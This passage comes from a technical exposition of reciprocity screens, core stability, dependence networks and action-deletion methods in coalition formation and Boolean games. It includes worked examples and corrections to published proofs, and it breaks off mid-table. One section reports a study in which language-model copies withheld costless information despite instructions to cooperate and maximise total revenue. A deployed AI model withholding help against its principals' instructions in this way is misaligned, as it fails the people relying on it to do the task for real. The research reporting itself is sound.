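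To prevent this, Boella and colleagues suggest counting a group as able to achieve a goal only if all its members are "necessary or at least useful". A member can be useful without being necessary. In the chips game, agent 2 can fill agent 4's boxes alone, so agent 3 is not necessary in the group {2, 3}, but it is still useful because its blue chip leaves agent 2 with a spare one for somebody else.

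The paper says that every member of a group must be necessary, but its list includes groups like {2, 3}. Under the stated rule, agent 2 could get its chips only from agent 1 alone or agent 4 alone, and agent 4 only from agent 2. That would leave 51 candidates, of which 4 would pass the do-ut-des test and 3 the indecomposable version. The rule would exclude ten reciprocal agreements before either test, even though every contributor in them supplies a chip and gets its own boxes filled.

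The analyst also has to decide when a group counts as able to achieve a goal. Boella and colleagues mention two possible standards, an 80% chance of success and a joint plan that works whatever the other agents do. A lower standard adds arrows to the network, so an agreement may pass even if an agent has only a fair chance of getting something in return.

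## What the reciprocity screen keeps and loses of the core

An analyst who screens agreements for reciprocity before testing them for stability needs to know whether the screen can throw away a stable one.

The reciprocity screen never removes an agreement in the strict core, but it can remove agreements that belong to the ordinary core. Chapter 4 of Sauro's thesis derives these results by adding preferences to the description of goals and commitments. *Reducing Coalition Structures via Agreement Specification* (Boella, Sauro and van der Torre, 2005) states the main results in two pages, without the proofs.

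### Reciprocity with utilities

An agreement commits an agent if the agent has to do something under it. Write uᵢ(X) for agent i's utility under agreement X. Agreement Y beats agreement X if

- uᵢ(Y) ≥ uᵢ(X) for every agent i that Y commits, and
- uⱼ(Y) > uⱼ(X) for at least one agent j, whether or not Y commits it.

The thesis calls an agreement X q-do-ut-des (q for quantitative) if no other agreement Y would make someone better off while leaving everyone Y commits at least as well off as under X. Agents that Y leaves out may lose everything they had under X, but Y does not need their consent.

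Here, an agreement X is in the core if no agent would be better off with no agreement at all, and no other agreement gives every agent it commits strictly more than X does. The first condition covers a single agent walking away, which the second does not, because that agent commits itself to nothing.

The strict core consists of exactly the q-do-ut-des agreements. The agent who must gain can join the objecting coalition even if it has no work to do, and then one member of that coalition gains and none loses.

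### Three theorems

According to Sauro's Theorem 10, every q-do-ut-des agreement is in the core. Suppose an agreement X is outside the core. If some agent would be better off with no agreement, the empty agreement beats X, because that agent prefers it and it commits nobody, so no committed agent can lose. Otherwise, some other agreement beats X by giving everyone it commits strictly more than X does. X is beaten in both cases, so it is not q-do-ut-des.

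The other two theorems need a condition on preferences. An agent's utility must depend only on which of its own goals it gets and which obligations it takes on, and

- with the same obligations, more goals make the agent strictly better off;
- with the same goals, more obligations make it strictly worse off.

The condition leaves open whether a particular goal is worth a particular obligation. Two agents can disagree completely about that and both satisfy it.

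Theorem 11 states that, under this condition, every q-do-ut-des agreement passes the do-ut-des test. If an agreement X fails the test, one can drop some of its commitments so that at least one participant has the same goals and fewer obligations, while every remaining contributor keeps all its goals. By the condition, that participant is strictly better off and the remaining contributors are no worse off, so the smaller agreement beats X.

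Theorem 12 shows that the q-do-ut-des screen never removes every objection to an unstable agreement. If any agreement beats an agreement X, then some agreement that passes the screen also beats X.

For the proof, suppose Y beats X but fails the screen. Then Y contains a smaller agreement Z that some participant in Y strictly prefers to Y, and everyone with a commitment in Z is at least as well off under Z as under Y. All these agents take part in Y, so they do at least as well under Y as under X. They therefore do at least as well under Z as under X, and the participant who prefers Z does strictly better, so Z beats X. If Z also fails the screen, the same step produces a still smaller agreement. Each round drops at least one commitment, so the process must end, at the latest with the empty agreement, which passes the screen.

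With these theorems, an analyst can find every q-do-ut-des agreement by comparing only the agreements that pass the screen. Boella and colleagues state their version for systems where separate groups can always do their work side by side, but none of the steps above uses that assumption.

### Five possible favours

Take four agents who each have one goal, worth 5 to the agent who wants it. They could do each other five favours:

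| Commitment | Who helps | Whose goal | Cost to the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent 2 | Agent 1 | 2 |
| B | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | 1 |
| C | Agent 3 | Agent 2 | 1 |
| D | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | 4 |
| E | Agent 1 | Agent 4 | 1 |

Five commitments have 32 subsets, including the empty one. B and C serve the same goal, so excluding the eight subsets that contain both leaves 24 candidates.

Only three of the 24 pass the do-ut-des test: no agreement, AB and CD. Agent 4 cannot do anything for anybody, so no agreement containing E can pass. Agent 1 can get help only through A and agent 3 only through D, so B needs A and C needs D. Agent 2 has a reason to do A only if the agreement includes B, and a reason to do D only if it includes C. An agreement that passes must therefore include both A and B or neither, and both C and D or neither. B and C exclude each other, so the two pairs cannot be combined.

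The payoffs of these three agreements, and of one that fails the screen, are:

| Agreement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| ABE | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

AB beats having no agreement because both agents it commits gain. It also beats CD, because agent 1 goes from 0 to 4 and agent 2 from 1 to 3. Agent 3 loses 4, but this doesn't count because AB doesn't commit agent 3. Neither alternative beats AB, since CD would lower agent 2's payoff and nobody would gain from having no agreement. So AB is the only q-do-ut-des agreement, and by Theorem 10 it is in the core.

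Without the screen, the analyst must check all 24 candidates. Twenty of them leave some agent with less than zero, and that agent would leave the agreement. The table lists the other four. AB blocks both the empty agreement and CD, because agents 1 and 2 do strictly better under AB than under either. Nothing blocks AB or ABE, so the core contains both, while the strict core contains only AB.

The example also illustrates Theorem 12. ABE beats CD because agents 1 and 2 get 3 each instead of 0 and 1. ABE fails the screen, but dropping E leaves AB, which also beats CD. Without E, agent 4 no longer gains 5, and agent 1 gets 1 more than under ABE.

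### The indifferent partner

The screen removes ABE because agent 1 does a favour for agent 4 and gets nothing back. Agent 1 would prefer AB, which lowers its cost by 1, but it needs agent 2, the only agent that can achieve agent 1's goal. Agent 2 gets 3 under both agreements. An ordinary objection requires every member to gain, so agent 2 does not join and ABE stays in the core.

If we remove agent 3 along with C and D, the core is still AB and ABE, so three agents are enough for the two tests to give different results. Sauro's thesis also has a three-agent case, Example 15.

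Whether losing ABE is a defect depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the agents have not signed anything yet, agent 1 can refuse ABE and offer AB, and agent 2 has no reason to turn it down. The screen then gives the more sensible answer. If ABE is already in force and agent 2 would have to agree to change it, agent 2 might well not bother, and an analyst who wants to know which arrangements will last should keep ABE on the list. (If agent 4 could pay, it could offer agent 1 anything between 1 and 5 for the favour, and the gift would become a purchase.)

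The screen can also remove the whole core. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 can make the exchange AB as before, and that three friends, P, Q and R, each value a trip to a lake at 5. Any two of them can hire a tandem, and the ride costs each rider 1 with their favourite partner and 2 with the other. P's favourite is Q, Q's is R and R's is P. Whichever pair rides, one of the two would prefer to ride with the friend left behind, who would also gain from the switch. So the three friends have no stable arrangement among themselves.

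Now suppose agent 1 can drive R to the lake at a cost of 1. If agent 1 drives and P and Q take the tandem, R gets there with no effort and has no reason to ride with Q. Agent 1 would like to stop driving, but agent 2 is again indifferent. This arrangement is in the core, and it depends entirely on a gift. No agreement that passes the reciprocity screen is in the core here, so an analyst who tested only those agreements would wrongly conclude that the core is empty.

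### Screening the objections only

The screen does damage by removing candidates. It can remove objections harmlessly because the proof of Theorem 12 also works for ordinary objections. If Y gives everyone it commits strictly more than X does, and Y fails the screen, then the smaller agreement Z leaves everyone it commits at least as well off as Y does, and so strictly better off than X does. If Z is empty, the participant who prefers it to Y also prefers no agreement to X, and can walk away.

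An analyst who wants the full core can therefore keep every candidate and test it only against objections that pass the screen. In the five-favour example, comparing each of the 24 candidates with each of the others takes up to 552 comparisons. Using only the three screened objections cuts this to 69 and still gives the full core, AB and ABE. Screening the candidates as well cuts it to six but misses ABE, leaving only AB.

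| What the analyst screens | Comparisons at most | Strict core | Ordinary core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 552 | AB | AB, ABE |
| Objections only | 69 | AB | AB, ABE |
| Candidates and objections | 6 | AB | Misses ABE |

To screen for core agreements, the analyst should use the plain do-ut-des test rather than the indecomposable version. When two separate pairs exchange favours, the combined agreement is in the strict core because every agent gets what it wants, but the indecomposable test rejects it. Each pair's exchange passes the test by itself, but if it is the whole outcome, the other pair would gain by making its own exchange. Comparing the surviving agreements would therefore eliminate them all, unless the analyst first combines compatible exchanges.

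There may also be no q-do-ut-des agreement. If D cost agent 2 only 2 instead of 4, agent 2 would get 3 from either exchange. AB and CD would then beat each other, since in each case agent 2 loses nothing and its new partner gains. No agreement would be q-do-ut-des, although AB and CD would both be in the ordinary core. Both pass the screen and are removed only in the comparison that follows, so an analyst left with no agreement can apply the ordinary test to those that passed the screen.

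### Agents who care about each other

This assumes that an agent's utility depends only on its own goals and obligations. If agent 1 cares about agent 4, the favour also brings agent 1 some benefit.

How much agent 1 cares makes a difference. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) describes three degrees of altruism from earlier work by Kerkmann and others. Selfish-first players consider their friends' interests only to break ties. Equal-treatment players weigh their own interests and their friends' equally. Altruistic-treatment players put their friends' interests first and use their own only to break ties.

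Suppose agent 4 is agent 1's only friend. If agent 1 is selfish-first, it still prefers AB, because it gets 4 rather than 3, and the screen gives the right answer. If agent 1 values agent 4's payoff as much as its own, it prefers ABE, where the total is 3 + 5 = 8, to AB, where it is 4. Any weight above one fifth on agent 4's payoff is enough, since the favour lowers agent 1's payoff by 1 and raises agent 4's by 5. ABE then beats AB and is the only agreement in the strict core, but the do-ut-des test still rejects it.

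Making the right agent slightly altruistic can also prevent the screen from losing part of the core. Suppose agent 2 is selfish-first and its only friend is agent 1. Agent 2 gets 3 under both AB and ABE, so it breaks the tie in agent 1's favour and joins the objection to ABE. The ordinary core then shrinks to AB, which the screen keeps.

More altruism also does not always mean more stability. *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (2023) proves that when players are selfish-first, there is always a division into coalitions that is in the strict core. One such division puts each player in the same coalition as all its friends, all their friends, and so on. When players give their friends more weight, this division can be unstable. In one example, it puts everyone in the grand coalition, but three players would rather leave.

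If the analyst lists agent 1's wish to help as a goal of its own, as the previous section proposed, ABE passes the screen, because dropping E would now leave one of agent 1's goals unmet. Omitting a strong wish can make the screen reject the right answer, but listing a weak one does no harm, since the later comparison will remove ABE if the wish is worth less than the cost.

The screen's result sometimes depends on whose goal the analyst writes down. Boella and colleagues mention someone who helps the son of a neighbour's friend because the neighbour looks after the helper's pets during the holidays. The agreement fails the screen if the analyst lists the help as the son's goal, because the help then looks like a gift. Listing it as the neighbour's goal makes it an ordinary exchange.

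### Help that costs nothing

The preference condition also fails if an obligation is no burden. Suppose agent 1 loses nothing by doing the favour for agent 4, perhaps because it only has to forward a document. ABE then gives agents 1 and 2 the same 4 and 3 as AB, and gives agent 4 its 5. So ABE beats AB and is the only q-do-ut-des agreement.

The screen still rejects ABE, because the do-ut-des test treats having fewer obligations as a gain, whatever those obligations cost. Theorem 11 therefore fails. Theorem 12 also fails, because ABE is the only agreement that beats AB. An analyst comparing the three agreements that pass the screen would still choose AB and would have no sign that anything was wrong. The simplest precaution is to remove costless favours from the network before screening and add them back afterwards.

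Agents may not do a favour just because it is free, though. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with eight language models released in 2025. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that needed pieces of information held by other copies. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept it. Each copy earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, but the instructions told every copy to cooperate and maximise total revenue.

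A simple program that always asked and always answered completed about 204 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that, and o3 only 17%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues first had the system send every request automatically, so the models mainly had to decide whether to answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro rose to 99%, while o3 stayed low, at 15%. When the system instead answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, which showed that it could do the work but its copies had not been passing on the information.

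One result makes it harder to attribute this to unwillingness alone. In the ordinary version, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received and completed 50% of the possible tasks, but with automatic requests it completed only 17%. The flood of requests seems to have changed how the copies behaved. Still, every model had the same payoffs, and some helped freely while others mostly did not, so an analyst cannot tell whether agents will help just from knowing that helping would not lower their payoffs. A small bonus for each truthful answer, which in the terms used here gives the helper a goal of its own, improved cooperation among the models that had withheld information.

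### Favours repaid later

Agent 1 might help agent 4 today because it expects help in return next month. If agent 4 promises that help and somebody can enforce the promise, the analyst should add it to the network as a sixth commitment, F, even though it comes later. The agreement ABEF then passes the do-ut-des test, because agent 1's needs lead to agent 4 and agent 4's lead back to agent 1.

An unwritten expectation is harder to include because a dependence network contains only commitments. If the later favour would be worth 5 to agent 1, helping now benefits agent 1 on average when the chance of receiving that favour is better than one in five, but E still looks like a gift. Boella and colleagues distinguish short coalitions, such as a single sale on eBay, from long ones, such as a marriage or NATO. Their test fits the sale much better, because a list of what spouses owe each other on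 a particular day would make many ordinary kindnesses look like mistakes.

### Disagreements about who can do what

In the 2009 article, Boella and colleagues assume that all agents know the real dependencies. But agents decide what to sign based on what they believe, and mistaken beliefs can make the screen reject coalitions it should keep, or the reverse.

If agent 2 can achieve agent 1's goal but agent 1 doubts it, agent 1 sees commitment A as worthless and B as a gift. It therefore refuses AB, the only agreement the analyst expects. If agent 1 wrongly believes that agent 4 can do it a favour in return for E, it may sign an agreement that the analyst has already removed, knowing that agent 4 can't do the favour.

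One remedy is to draw a separate network for each agent and keep an agreement only if it passes in the network of every agent it commits. This predicts what the agents would accept, but not whether they will be satisfied later. Another is for agents with different views to negotiate a shared network first, using a procedure that Conte and Sichman proposed. The do-ut-des test builds on their graphs. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) combines dependence networks with multi-context systems, a formalism for linking separate bodies of knowledge, and uses a possibilistic version to handle uncertainty.

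### What the analyst can do without

One argument for the screen is that it needs little information. The analyst has to know who wants what and who would do what for whom, but not how much anything is worth. The theorems then hold for every set of utilities that meets the preference condition.

In the example of the five favours, the screen leaves the same three survivors whether D has a cost of 4 or 1, so the analyst can run it before anyone has estimated costs or benefits. The comparison after the screen leaves AB when the cost is 4, but CD when it is 1, because agent 2 would then get 4 from CD and only 3 from AB. Even this comparison doesn't require numbers. The analyst only needs to know that each agent would rather make its exchange than have no agreement, and to ask agent 2 which of the two exchanges it prefers.

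Boella and colleagues point out that the screen also works with a partial view of the system. An analyst who doesn't know about agent 3 can still reject ABE. As long as the preference condition holds, nothing learned later will put ABE in the strict core, because the agents could always drop E and keep AB. Accepting AB is more provisional. If D costs 1, AB still passes the screen, and the analyst can see that it is unstable only after learning that agent 3 exists and has made agent 2 a better offer.

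## Screening when agreements cannot be enforced

The reciprocity screen assumes that nobody can break an agreement once everybody has accepted it, but many agents have no way to enforce one. For example, when two computers trade storage for processing time, there may be nothing to stop either from using the other's resources without providing its own. For such cases, an analyst needs the strictest version of the core, strong Nash equilibrium, in which a coalition can object by changing its own actions while everyone else's actions stay the same.

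Sauro and colleagues present two ways to narrow the search for this core in cooperative Boolean games, where each agent has one goal and uses its own resources to act. One breaks the game into smaller games, and the other deletes actions that no agent would keep performing.

### Stable sets

Both methods use a dependence network. In the simpler kind, an arrow runs from agent i to agent j if some action of j can affect whether i achieves its goal, even if i doesn't need j. Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang (2008), in *Dependencies between players in Boolean games*, give the example of an agent who controls a and wants "a or b". An arrow runs from this agent to the agent who controls b, even though the first agent could achieve its goal by doing a. An arrow also runs from i to j if i needs j not to interfere.

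A set of agents is stable if no arrow leaves it, so that nothing outsiders do can affect its members' goals. (These sets have no connection with von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets, which are sets of allocations.)

In the main example from Sauro and colleagues, four agents plan a holiday. Each can go to the seaside at a cost of 2 and to the mountains at a cost of 1.

| Agent | Goal | Arrows to other agents |
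|---|---|---|
| 1 | To be in the same place as agent 2 | 2 |
| 2 | To be at the seaside with agent 1 | 1 |
| 3 | To be with agent 2 in a place where agent 1 is not | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | To be in the mountains with agent 3 | 3 |

The game allows an agent to make both trips, so there are eight possible actions and 2⁸ = 256 outcomes. The stable sets are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and all four agents.

Agents 1 and 2 can be treated as playing a separate game with 16 outcomes. The only outcome in the core is that both go to the seaside and neither goes to the mountains. Agent 1 would prefer to meet in the mountains, which is cheaper, but agent 2 would not achieve its goal there. If they don't meet at the seaside, either someone is paying for a useless trip and can cancel it, or both are at home and would gain by going to the seaside together.

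Sauro and colleagues prove that any core outcome of the whole game is also a core outcome for each stable set considered separately. If some members of a stable set could gain by changing their actions in the set's own game, they could make the same change in the whole game, and outsiders could not prevent the gain. So in every core outcome of the holiday game, agents 1 and 2 are at the seaside.

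The analyst can now add agent 3, who has four combinations of trips to choose from. None achieves agent 3's goal, because agent 1 is with agent 2, so agent 3 stays at home. Agent 4 also has four combinations and stays at home because agent 3 is not in the mountains. The search has examined 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 outcomes instead of 256 and found the only one in the core.

The analyst can also use stable sets that are not nested, as long as together they include every agent. The analyst finds the core of each set and combines one outcome from each core, choosing outcomes that agree about any agent who belongs to more than one set. These combinations are exactly the core outcomes of the whole game.

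Bonzon and colleagues had used the same method for ordinary Nash equilibria. In one of their games, agent 3 wants to act, agent 1 wants to do the same as agent 3, and agent 2 wants to do the opposite. The sets {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both stable. In the first, both agents act, and in the second, only agent 3 does. Because agent 3 acts in both, the two solutions can be combined to solve the whole game. Bonzon and colleagues count up to 36 checks of the agents' goals for the undivided game and 17 after the split.

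The answers for different sets of agents may also conflict. Suppose agent 3 controls a light switch and doesn't care about its position. Agents 1 and 2 play matching pennies when the light is on, agents 4 and 5 play it when the light is off, and each pair is satisfied when it isn't playing. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} each have a nonempty core, but the first requires the light to be off and the second requires it to be on, so the core of the whole game is empty.

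### Which coalitions need checking

Stable sets also reduce the number of objecting coalitions to check. If a coalition D blocks an outcome and some of its members belong to a stable set C, those members can object without the rest of D. Their goals depend only on agents in C, so they gain just as much if the members of D outside C keep their old actions.

The analyst can therefore check each strongly connected part of the network separately. Two agents are in the same part if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other agents. Arrows may lead from one part to another, but then no route leads back. Among the parts that contain members of D, at least one has no route to any of the others. That part and everything reachable from it form a stable set. The only members of D in this set are those in the chosen part, so they can object without the rest of D.

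In the holiday game, the parts are {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. The analyst has to check the four single agents and the pair {1, 2}, which is 5 of the 15 coalitions.

The same argument also applies inside the coalition D, using only the arrows between its members. If part of D does not depend on the rest, it can object without them. So it is enough to check single agents and strongly connected groups, in which every member depends on every other, directly or through other members. If twenty agents form a ring and each depends only on the next, the full ring is strongly connected, but no smaller group of two or more is, because leaving out any agent breaks the ring. Only the twenty single agents and the full ring need checking, instead of all 1,048,575 coalitions.

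This is a kind of reciprocity among the objectors. The analyst can safely ignore groups whose members do not all depend on one another, just as the analyst could ignore objections that failed the do-ut-des test in the previous section. The two conditions differ because an arrow in this network can represent harm as well as help.

If the arrows never form a circle, only single agents need checking, so the core is the same as the set of Nash equilibria. Bonzon and colleagues prove that such a game always has at least one. In their example, three friends are deciding whether to go to a party. Agent 1 wants to go, agent 2 wants to do whatever agent 1 does, and agent 3 wants to go with agent 2 but without agent 1. Going costs nothing. Agent 1 goes, so agent 2 goes too. Agent 3 cannot achieve its goal, so it may go or stay away, and both outcomes are in the core. Reciprocal exchange is impossible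 in such a game because it requires a circle of arrows.

The problem can be hard even when there are few arrows. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011), by Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, shows that deciding whether a strong Nash equilibrium exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy even when no player depends on more than three others. Checking even a short list of coalitions can take a lot of work, because a coalition that controls twenty actions has more than a million joint plans. If every agent can affect every other, screening does not shorten the list.

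These reductions hold however outsiders behave, even though outsiders' behaviour complicates the definition of the core in *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023). If some members of a coalition do not depend on the rest, they are unaffected by whether the rest join the plan, keep their old actions or try to do damage. The analyst can therefore check the same short list of coalitions under alpha-effectivity, the assumption that suits binding agreements. The next method works only when agreements are not binding.

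### Deleting actions

In the holiday game, agent 2 will never go to the mountains. The trip costs 1 and cannot help to achieve agent 2's own goal. If an outcome includes it, agent 2 can cancel the trip and save the money, whatever the others are doing. Sauro and colleagues call an action like this unfavourable and use it to simplify the whole game. They call the procedure Delta-reduction:

1. Write each goal as a list of alternative ways to achieve it, each saying which actions must happen and which must not.
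2. Find an action that has a cost and that none of the alternatives for its owner's goal requires.
3. Delete the action, along with every alternative, for any agent, that requires it. If an alternative requires the action not to happen, delete just that requirement, which is now met.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no unfavourable actions left.

Deleting one action can make another unfavourable. The holiday game takes three rounds:

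| Round | Trips deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 2 to the mountains, agent 4 to the seaside | Neither trip can help its owner |
| 2 | Agents 1 and 3 to the mountains | Both wanted to meet agent 2 there |
| 3 | Agent 4 to the mountains | Agent 4 wanted to meet agent 3 there |

The seaside trips of agents 1, 2 and 3 remain, so there are 2³ = 8 outcomes left. Sauro and colleagues say that only subsets of agent 1's and agent 2's trips can be in the core, which would leave four outcomes. But their rule doesn't delete agent 3's trip, because agent 3 would achieve its goal if agent 2 went to the seaside without agent 1. Of the eight outcomes, only the one in which agents 1 and 2 go and agent 3 stays at home is in the core.

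The analyst can also combine the two methods. After the reduction, agents 1 and 2 have only four outcomes between them, and agent 3 has two choices.

| Method | Outcomes examined |
|---|---|
| Neither | 256 |
| Stable sets | 24 |
| Delta-reduction | 8 |
| Both | 6 |

The first step of the reduction can take a lot of computation. If an agent wants twenty chores done and either of two neighbours could do each one, there are 2²⁰ ways to achieve the goal. An action may also appear in a goal without making a difference to it, and Sauro and colleagues note that removing all such actions from goals is a coNP-complete problem. They suggest treating every action that appears in a goal as relevant. This may add arrows to the network and keep some useless actions, but it never removes a core outcome.

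The reduction depends only on whether an action has a cost, not on the size of the cost, so it treats two games that differ only in the amounts the same way. In the earlier concert example, each agent found a different concert cheaper, and meeting at either was in the core. If Stravinsky were cheaper for both, they would switch together from Bach to Stravinsky, and only Stravinsky would be in the core. Delta-reduction deletes nothing in either game, since each agent's own attendance is part of its goal.

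### Outcomes that only look stable

Delta-reduction never loses a core outcome. An outcome that contains an unfavourable action is not in the core, because the action's owner can object alone. If an outcome without such actions is in the core of the original game, it stays in the core of the reduced game, because the reduction gives no coalition new plans.

Having fewer plans can also make an unstable outcome look stable. In the exchange of favours, neither agent's help serves its own goal, so the reduction deletes both actions as unfavourable. The only outcome left is that nobody acts, and nobody can object to it because the agents have no actions left. In the original game, they would object by helping each other, and the core is empty.

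Sauro and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced game can have a larger core, but their example of it doesn't work. It has three agents:

| Agent | Actions and costs | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a costs 1 | b |
| 2 | b costs 1, c costs 2 | Either a, or both c and d |
| 3 | d costs 2 | Both b and c |

The paper deletes a, which does nothing for agent 1, and says that the outcome in which only c and d happen is then in the core. But agent 3 does d at a cost of 2 without achieving its goal, because b does not happen, so it would drop d in both the reduced game and the original. Completing the reduction also deletes b and d, then c, leaving only the outcome in which nobody acts. In the original game, agents 1 and 2 object to that outcome by doing a and b, which achieves both their goals at a cost of 1 each. The example therefore shows that the reduction can add a false core outcome, though not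 the one the paper names.

The mistake arises because the reduction removes both candidates and objections. An outcome that contains a favour is unstable here, so it can safely be removed from the candidates, but not from the objections, because a coalition can object with a plan that is itself unstable. The reverse was true in the previous section, where the reciprocity screen could safely remove objections but sometimes lost core outcomes by removing candidates.

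### The favours that reciprocity accepts

An unfavourable action may be very useful to somebody else. The do-ut-des test accepts such an action if the agent performs it to get something in return. Another example from Sauro and colleagues, in which every action has a cost of 1, shows how much the two screens can differ.

| Agent | Actions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b and e | a |
| 2 | d | Both c and e |
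| 3 | a | Both b and c |
| 4 | c | d |

If all five actions happen, every agent achieves its goal. Agent 1 gets a payoff of 4 and the others get 5 each, whereas all would get 0 if nobody acted. The agreement is reciprocal. Agent 1 needs agent 3, agents 2 and 3 each need agents 1 and 4, and agent 4 needs agent 2. These needs connect every contributor to everyone it helps, so the agreement passes even the indecomposable do-ut-des test. If the agents can enforce it, it is also stable, because in any smaller group at least one member would not achieve its goal.

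Delta-reduction deletes all five actions because none of them serves the goal of the agent who performs it. Sauro and colleagues conclude that the core can contain only the outcome in which nobody acts. But all four agents would gain by acting together, so that outcome is not in the core either, and without enforcement the core of this game is empty.

The same thing happens in any game made up entirely of favours, where every action has a cost and agents can achieve their goals only through others' actions. The core can contain at most one outcome, "nobody acts". If the do-ut-des test accepts some agreement, the agents in it would all gain by carrying it out, so they object to doing nothing and the core is empty. If the test accepts no agreement, no group can achieve all its members' goals, and doing nothing is stable. The test is still useful here, but an agreement it accepts shows that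 the core is empty.

Cooperation can survive without enforcement when each agent has its own reason to do its part. Agents 1 and 2 both pay to go to the seaside, and neither has to trust the other's promise to keep paying. If agent 2 is there, agent 1 wants to be there too. An agent that has promised to return a favour has no such reason to keep its promise.

An analyst who finds the core too strict when it is empty can use coalition-proof Nash equilibrium instead, which ignores plans that some of the objectors would abandon. Whenever Delta-reduction deletes every action, "nobody acts" passes this test, although it need not be in the core. It passes because any other plan eventually fails as agents, one after another, drop actions that no longer help them.

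### Checking the survivors in the original game

In 2013, Sauro and colleagues published an algorithm that combines stable sets with Delta-reduction. They wrote it in Prolog, a logic programming language, and report that the two methods improved the computation of the core in experiments. Wang and Liu's *An Algorithm for Computing Core of Boolean Game* (2018) also splits the game into stable sets. It adds a second decomposition, based on which actions appear in the same goals, to reduce the work of generating candidate outcomes.

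Other programs search for core outcomes without splitting the game first. In *Using Answer Set Programming for Solving Boolean Games*, De Clercq, De Cock and colleagues translate the game into logical rules and give them to a general-purpose solver. They tested the method on games in which people choose projects according to who else takes part. In one experiment, joining a project could have a cost and nobody could join more than one. With 5 to 50 agents and 100 random games for each setting, finding a core outcome took longer than finding a Nash equilibrium. The researchers consider the method suitable for medium-sized problems.

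An analyst could run Delta-reduction first and give such a solver the smaller game. The core of the reduced game may contain outcomes that are not in the core of the original game, so the analyst would have to test each outcome the solver finds with all the original actions restored.

This second test only needs to check whether two or more agents would jointly object to a surviving outcome. An agent never has a reason to use a restored action alone, because the action has a cost and does nothing for the agent's goal while the others' actions stay the same. In the holiday game, only the coalition of agents 1 and 2 is left to test. Agent 2 already achieves its goal at the lowest possible cost, so no joint plan could make it better off, and the seaside outcome is in the core.

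The analyst has to choose these coalitions from the original dependence network, because deleting actions also deletes arrows. In the exchange of favours, the reduced network has no arrows, so an analyst who used it would see no reason to check the two agents as a pair. The original network has an arrow in each direction, so the pair is on the list, and its objection shows that the core is empty.

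## Making reciprocity a rule of the game

Without a contract, the exchange of favours fails because each agent gains by withholding its own help. If the agents swap controls, agent 1 decides whether agent 2 helps, and agent 2 decides whether agent 1 helps. Each wants the other's help, so both favours happen and neither agent has a reason to stop them.

In *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* (2010), Grossi and Turrini built a theory of cooperation on swaps like this. They change the game so that coalitions can act only through reciprocal agreements, then take the core of the new game. The do-ut-des screen instead leaves the game unchanged and uses reciprocity to find its core with less work.

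### Acting in somebody else's interest

In this theory, agent i depends on agent j at an outcome if j's action there is best for i. Write σ for the outcome, σⱼ for j's action and σ₋ⱼ for everyone else's actions. Then i depends on j if

uᵢ(σⱼ, σ₋ⱼ) ≥ uᵢ(τⱼ, σ₋ⱼ) for every action τⱼ that j could take instead.

If i and j are the same agent, this is the usual definition of a best response. A stronger kind of dependence requires j's action to be dominant for i, meaning that it is at least as good for i as any other action j could take, whatever everyone else does.

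The dependence networks of earlier sections described a whole game, but here each outcome has its own arrows. In the exchange of favours:

- If neither agent helps, each depends only on itself.
- If both help, each depends on the other.
- If only agent 1 helps, agent 2 depends on agent 1 and on itself, and agent 1 depends on nobody.

An outcome is reciprocal if the agents can be divided into rings in which each agent depends on the next. An agent that acts in its own interest counts as a ring of one. Mutual help and mutual inaction are therefore both reciprocal, but a one-sided favour is not.

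### Swapping horses

Grossi and Turrini prove that an outcome is reciprocal exactly when some swap of actions among the agents makes it an equilibrium. The swap gives each agent control of the action of the next agent in its ring. Each action is then controlled by an agent for whom it is best, so no agent wants to change it. Conversely, if an outcome is an equilibrium after a swap, each agent depends on the one whose action it controls, and following these links always leads back to the starting agent. A swap may also leave every agent in control of its own action, so every ordinary Nash equilibrium is reciprocal. The theorem also holds for dominant actions, with a dominant-strategy equilibrium in place of a Nash equilibrium.

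They illustrate this with a story by Rohit Parikh. A stranger offers $100 to whichever of two horsemen owns the slower horse. Both hold back, and the race never finishes. A second stranger tells them to swap horses. Each man now wants the horse he is riding to beat his own, so both ride as fast as they can.

The race is reciprocal, but it doesn't benefit both men. Bill's horse can run 30 miles per hour and Joe's 35, so Bill wins the $100. Joe gets nothing, the same as if neither horse had moved.

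### Agreements and the dependence game

An agreement in this theory is a reciprocal outcome and a swap that makes it an equilibrium. Grossi and Turrini concentrate on agreements based on dominant actions. The exchange of favours has two such agreements. Either both agents do nothing and keep their own controls, or both help and swap controls.

A coalition can object to an agreement by making a different one among its own members, with a swap that stays inside the coalition. The outsiders must be able to complete this new agreement with one of their own. The objection succeeds, and the original agreement is dominated, if every such completion makes all the coalition's members strictly better off than they were under the original. In the exchange of favours, the pair can object to doing nothing by swapping controls and helping each other, but no objection to mutual help succeeds.

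The dependence game gives coalitions only these powers. Grossi and Turrini's main theorem is that an agreement is undominated exactly when its outcome is in the core of the dependence game.

The paper's formula for a coalition's powers omits the condition that the swap stays inside the coalition, and the theorem fails without it. Suppose helping agent 1 lowers agent 2's utility by 2, while agent 1's help raises it by only 1, so agent 2 prefers no exchange. Taken literally, the formula lets agent 1 force the exchange alone, because only one agreement contains agent 1's half of the swap. Doing nothing would then be undominated but outside the core.

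### Three jurors

In Grossi and Turrini's main example with three agents, each juror votes guilty or innocent. All three want a conviction, but each would prefer to leave the guilty votes to the others. A juror's payoff depends on its own vote and on the total number of guilty votes:

| Guilty votes | Payoff to a juror who voted guilty | Payoff to a juror who voted innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | – |
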